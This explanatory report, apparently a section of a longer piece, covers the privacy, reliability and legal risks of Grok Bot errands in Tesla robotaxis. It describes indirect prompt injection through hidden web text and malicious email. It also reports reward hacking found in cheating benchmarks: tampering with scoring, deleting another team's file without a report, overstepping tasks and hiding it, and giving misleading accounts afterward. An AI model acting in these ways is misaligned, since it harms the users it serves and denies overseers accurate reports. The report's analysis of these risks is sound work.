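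According to BAA Atlas' June 2026 summary, *Does Grok train on your data?*, SpaceXAI may train its models on people's prompts and Grok's answers, but users can turn this off in their settings, and Private Chat is exempt. Grok Bot, released two months later, uses Cursor's sign-in and privacy settings, so someone who wants to opt out completely should check both their Grok and Cursor settings.

### Whether Grok conversations are anonymous

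Tesla states on its Grok support page that conversations "remain anonymous to Tesla" and are not linked to the user or the vehicle. Tesla published the page before the Cybercab carried passengers, and it lists the models sold to private owners. The list includes the Model Y, but the instructions are for people using their own cars.

Even in a private car, the privacy promise is about what Tesla can see. SpaceXAI has to know which account is in use to open the right inbox. Teslarati described this limit more clearly in 2025, writing that conversations stay anonymous unless the user signs in to Grok.

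A signed-in rider is therefore not anonymous to SpaceXAI. Tesla may still be unable to read the conversation, and nothing suggests that it does. But Tesla has not extended the promise to robotaxis, where it already knows who booked the car and when they were in it. If SpaceXAI gave Tesla the times of a car's Grok requests, Tesla could easily work out who made them.

Tesla's notice allows the company to share personal data with affiliates, which include companies in which it has a substantial stake, and with contractors that process voice commands. Tesla's stake in SpaceX is probably too small to make SpaceXAI an affiliate, but SpaceXAI could count as a contractor, in which case it would be barred from using the data for other purposes.

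### Objections and the companies' answers

Albert Cahn, who runs the privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, doubts that carmakers can keep this kind of data anonymous, because it is hard to prevent people from being identified again (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk's latest blending of business interests*). He was talking about private cars, but a taxi service makes the problem worse because its booking records show who was in each car. Tesla says it removes or protects personal details before it receives analytics. That reduces the risk, though outsiders cannot check how well it works.

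Cahn also feared that police or immigration officials would use data from cars against the people in them. Tesla's notice allows it to disclose data when the law requires it, and in some other cases that Tesla judges appropriate. The notice leaves unclear what would happen to Grok conversations, which SpaceXAI holds.

Mathews asked in 2025 whether a wake phrase would limit which parts of a conversation Grok captured. Tesla and xAI did not respond, and no later answer has been found. The orange microphone symbol shows that the microphone is on, but not where the audio goes, and a companion may not know what it means. For its own sound analytics, Tesla makes the rider responsible for getting the other occupants' consent, but it has published no equivalent rule for Grok.

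SpaceXAI's record gives riders another reason for caution. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding assistant, uploaded far more of customers' code than it needed. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded up to that point, and the company said it never kept data from customers with a zero-retention agreement. It was unclear how customers could verify the deletion. Grok Build is a different product, so this does not show that Grok Bot collects too much. But riders who link their inboxes also have to trust what the company says about the data it stores and deletes.

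A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would bring trip records and Grok conversations under one owner. Tesla says it never sells personal data but reserves the right to transfer it in a merger. Neither company appears to have said whether it would keep the two sets of records separate.

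## Mistakes, manipulation and responsibility for what the agent does

Even when a taxi connects the right passenger to the right accounts, the agent can make an ordinary mistake, follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page, or take a shortcut its user would not have allowed. The few errands that people have publicly described in Teslas went well, but they are too small a sample to show how often the agent fails. The useful evidence therefore comes from tests of other agents and of the models behind them.

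### How small errors add up

An errand succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds. If each of *n* necessary steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the errand succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% reliability per step, a ten-step errand succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599).

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
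| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

Even a coffee order can take ten steps. The agent has to understand the request, find a shop, check that it is open, load the menu, choose the drink, the size and the milk, set a pickup time, pay, and report back.

The formula is pessimistic in one way, because it doesn't account for the agent noticing its own mistakes. If the agent caught and fixed half of them, the failure rate per step would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and ten steps would succeed about 78% of the time. Connectors also help, because one structured request can replace several clicks. At the original 95% success rate per step, a two-step errand succeeds about 90% of the time.

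Benchmarks measure success on whole tasks instead of individual steps. OSWorld, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong and other institutions released in 2024, has 369 tasks on a real computer desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet, changing a browser setting or moving information from an email into a document. People completed about 72% of them, and the best model at the time completed about 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. If a typical task took ten steps, the model would have completed each step correctly about 97% of the time. Newer models are stronger, but OSWorld does not include spoken requests, real payments or items that are out of stock.

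A success rate also doesn't show how much harm a failure does. The wrong milk spoils one coffee, while an email to the wrong person may be impossible to take back. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gives some idea of the range. It collects 3,607 incidents reported by users of AI agents. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them as negligible or minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. "Overeagerness" was the most common label, applied to 43% of the reports.

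Nobody has verified these reports, and many come from sites popular with programmers, whose agents mostly work on code. The collection also doesn't show how many jobs went well, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Still, it is easy to imagine an agent being overeager in a taxi. A passenger who only wants two clashing meetings separated might ask it to tidy up tomorrow's calendar, and it might move four others as well to make the day look neater.

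### Instructions hidden in a web page

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and the pages it reads as one stream of text. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as places where an attacker can put instructions for an agent to find. Security researchers call this "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent.

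Suppose a passenger asks for something to clean a leather seat. One of the product pages the agent opens contains instructions for AI shopping assistants, written in white on a white background, to treat this cleaner as the best match for every request and add two bottles to the cart. A person would not see these instructions, but the agent reads them along with the price and the reviews. If it mistakes them for its own instructions, the passenger gets two bottles of a cleaner that may not be the best one.

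This is more dangerous in an inbox than in a cart, because anybody can send a passenger an email. The programmer Simon Willison warned in 2025 about agents that can see private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Grok Bot can do all three through its Gmail connector.

How often such attacks work depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, includes a benchmark for indirect prompt injection that measures, among other things, the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that this chance ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's Claude models were close behind Google's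 best. The article gives no figure for Grok.

Small chances compound for attackers as well. If all 15 attacks had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% overall would mean about 17% for each attack, and 2.3% would mean about 0.15%. A model that resists almost every attempt can still fail against someone who keeps trying. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that a simple order to ignore previous instructions used to be enough, but attackers now write long, elaborate passages that gradually come to look like legitimate context.

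Defences reduce the risk but don't remove it. In August 2025, Anthropic tested a Chrome browser agent against 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without added defences and 11.2% of the time with them. One malicious email contained a request to delete messages for security reasons, and the undefended agent deleted them without checking with the user. The best results on Gray Swan's benchmark suggest that models have become much harder to fool since then.

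A test of Grok 4, a 2025 model, also shows how much depends on the developer's precautions. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Security Testing* found that without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, Grok 4 leaked restricted data and obeyed hostile instructions in over 99% of injection attempts. Basic safeguards fixed most of the easy failures. A strengthened prompt then raised the model's score for what SplxAI calls "business alignment" to 98%, but improved security only slightly. SplxAI sells security testing, and a finished product is very unlikely to run without a system prompt, so the 99% figure is weak evidence about Grok Bot.

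SpaceXAI checks for this problem. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes testing the model with AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks in which researchers plant attacks in the data. The tasks resemble what a passenger might request. But the test covers the underlying model, not Grok Bot, which adds protections and also gives the model real accounts to work in.

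### When the model cheats

An agent can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it and it has understood the request. One form of this is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to appear successful without properly doing the job.

Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Each model worked as an agent in 25 scenarios across 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. A run counted as cheating if the agent tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

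Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8%, and only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok, at 62.8%. The individual figures are imprecise. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. The 50-point gap between Grok and GPT-6.2 Astra is still far too large to be sampling error. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, but it says it funds its public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

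Gray Swan tested models in its own scenarios, not Grok Bot, the agent in Tesla's cars, which has SpaceXAI's instructions and a second model that reviews its actions. The scenarios presumably also offered a tempting shortcut, whereas most errands, such as ordering an iced coffee, offer no obvious way to cheat. A request like "Get my inbox to zero" is riskier, because an agent could archive every unread message and report success.

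The model that would do the work is also uncertain, because Grok Bot picks one for each task and could pick Opus 5.5. If it can also pick Grok 4.7, the same passenger could get a model that cheated in about one run in 25 for one task and a model that cheated in half of its runs for another.

Other models have this problem too. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published results from its cybersecurity tests. All five models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute classed a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The institute used an automated monitor to check each model's reasoning and actions, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some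 cases.

Such behaviour also occurs in agents' everyday work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and did something to hide it. Like the larger collection of user reports, the catalogue does not show how often this happens.

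### What approval steps can catch

The agent asks for approval first, at least for actions that its reviewing model flags, which partly addresses these worries. An approval step can turn a serious mistake into a short delay. If 40% of ten-step errands go wrong, as in the 95% example, and a passenger's final check catches half of the faulty ones, 20% of all errands still go wrong unnoticed.

How many mistakes a check catches depends on the kind of mistake. A passenger who expected a price of $8 can easily spot $80, but the wrong version of a product with a long name is harder to notice. Omissions are harder still, because an agent that forgets to move one of five meetings won't ask the passenger to approve leaving it where it was.

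Hidden instructions can also produce actions that look normal. If the agent asks to send a flight itinerary to an address that resembles the one the passenger's company uses, a busy passenger may agree. In the shopping example, adding two bottles to a cart costs nothing, so the agent would probably not ask. A separate reviewing model makes an attack harder because the attacker has to get past both models, but the reviewer may read some of the same text and make the same mistake.

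Approval protects the passenger least from a model that cheats when the passenger relies on the model's own account of what it did. The Next Web reported that when UK AISI's researchers asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. A card that shows an email's recipient and full text protects the passenger better than the agent's summary, because the software can take those details directly from the action it is about to carry out.

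People also stop paying attention, and some employees at SpaceXAI have already stopped supervising their bots closely. That is sensible if the bots have proved reliable, but a month of good results on routine tasks is weak evidence of how they will handle the first unusual one. Requiring approval for every action would not help, because people soon approve a long series of harmless requests without reading them.

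A purchase request is harder to check when the passenger hears it than when they read it. Grok might say, "One leather cleaner from Amazon, fourteen dollars, delivered to your home. Shall I order it?" The passenger might not notice that this leaves out the size of the bottle, the seller, the delivery date and whether the order will repeat every month. On a phone, they could see these details at a glance and look again at anything odd. If Grok read them all out, the passenger would have to remember them while listening for anything wrong.

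Some differences are hard to hear. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, and a passenger with both a Jon Smith and a John Smyth in their contacts can't tell by ear which one is about to get the email. Someone else in the car could also answer for the passenger.

Spoken approval suits familiar, cheap requests with one or two details to check, such as the usual coffee at the usual price. The passenger should read the details on a phone before approving an order from a new shop, a large payment or a message to someone outside their company.

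### Who answers for a wrong purchase

If a passenger asks for one bottle of cleaner and the agent buys a case of twelve for $96, the shop will normally treat the order as the passenger's. US law mostly supports the shop.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that Texas and every other state except New York have adopted, lets "electronic agents" form contracts. The term covers any program that acts without a person reviewing each action, including an online checkout. A contract can be valid even if nobody knew what the programs on either side were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

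A dispute would mainly be about attribution, or whose order it was. A passenger who signed in, linked a shopping account and asked for a cleaner would struggle to argue that the order was someone else's. That argument would be stronger if hidden text made the agent buy something the passenger never mentioned. The 1999 official comments on the uniform act treat an electronic agent as a tool and make its user responsible for the results. They also say that AI might one day act autonomously, and they leave room for courts to adapt.

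The uniform act lets an individual cancel some orders made by mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The rule fits the example badly because the passenger's own agent made the error. Most online shops also show a summary before payment, which probably counts as an opportunity to correct it, even if only the passenger's agent saw the page.

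Card protections have a similar gap. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The same limit applies to a debit card if the holder reports its loss or theft within two business days, and it rises after that. But if the passenger gave the agent the card, a purchase the agent makes will probably count as authorised, even if it chose badly. Credit card holders can also dispute a charge for goods that did not arrive as agreed, but that does not help when the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered.

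| What went wrong | Is the passenger probably bound? | Best first remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the request | Yes | Cancel the order or return the goods |
| Hidden text led the agent to buy something | Unclear | Tell the shop and the card issuer at once |
| Another person in the car gave the order | Unclear, and more likely if the passenger let them | Cancel, then dispute the charge if necessary |
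| The shop sent something other than what the agent ordered | Only to what the agent ordered | Refund from the shop, then a card dispute |

For most mistaken purchases, the shop's returns policy will be more useful than any of these laws. It covers goods such as a case of cleaner, but not a cup of coffee, a non-refundable flight or a restaurant deposit.

The passenger might also ask SpaceXAI to pay. Companies that sell software to consumers usually use their terms to disclaim responsibility for errors and cap what they owe, often at a small sum. Product liability law is unlikely to help, because it generally covers injuries and damaged property, not the price of something the buyer didn't want. Responsibility is divided even more widely when the passenger uses a ready-made bot from someone else. According to a notice on the page for Matt's Tesla bot, the bot may act on users' behalf, and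 they accept the terms by adding it. A claim against Tesla would be even weaker, since Tesla supplied only the car in which the passenger spoke.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Shops may also object to agents that make no mistakes. The only well-documented errand in a Tesla robotaxi used Amazon, which has been in court for the past year trying to keep another company's shopping agent off its site.

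Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts to browse and buy at their request, without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. Amazon argued that this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

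The dispute is about whose permission counts, Amazon's or its customers'. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon had probably not authorised the access, and that the customers' consent did not change this. The order never took effect. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

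On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to decide how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court held that the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

Much of the reasoning depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On* points out that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

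Grok Bot's browser, by contrast, runs in Cursor's cloud, so a machine that belongs to the agent's provider contacts Amazon. Amazon could therefore argue that SpaceXAI accesses its site in a way that Perplexity did not. SpaceXAI could reply that each user has a dedicated virtual machine, which is in effect a computer the user rents. The ruling does not settle the question, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided on the facts presented. The ruling also does not bind federal courts in Texas, which is in a different circuit.

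The question would matter less if the agent reached Amazon through a connector that Amazon had approved. Tribuna reports that errands in the robotaxis run through connectors, which suggests that it did, but nobody has published how Merritt's cleaning product got into his cart.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider its ruling. It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, filed a brief supporting the petition. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the association argued that the decision left it deeply unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does.

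That concern goes beyond the CFAA, because treating the customer as the one who enters the shop could easily lead to holding the customer alone responsible for what the agent buys there. The court ruled only on who accesses a computer under a law against hacking. A court hearing a dispute over twelve bottles of cleaner would apply contract law.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* noted that the lawsuit continues because the August decision sent it back to the lower court. The ruling does not require Amazon to allow agents. Amazon can still try to block them by technical means, so an errand that worked in a taxi in October could fail on a later ride even if Tesla and SpaceXAI change nothing.
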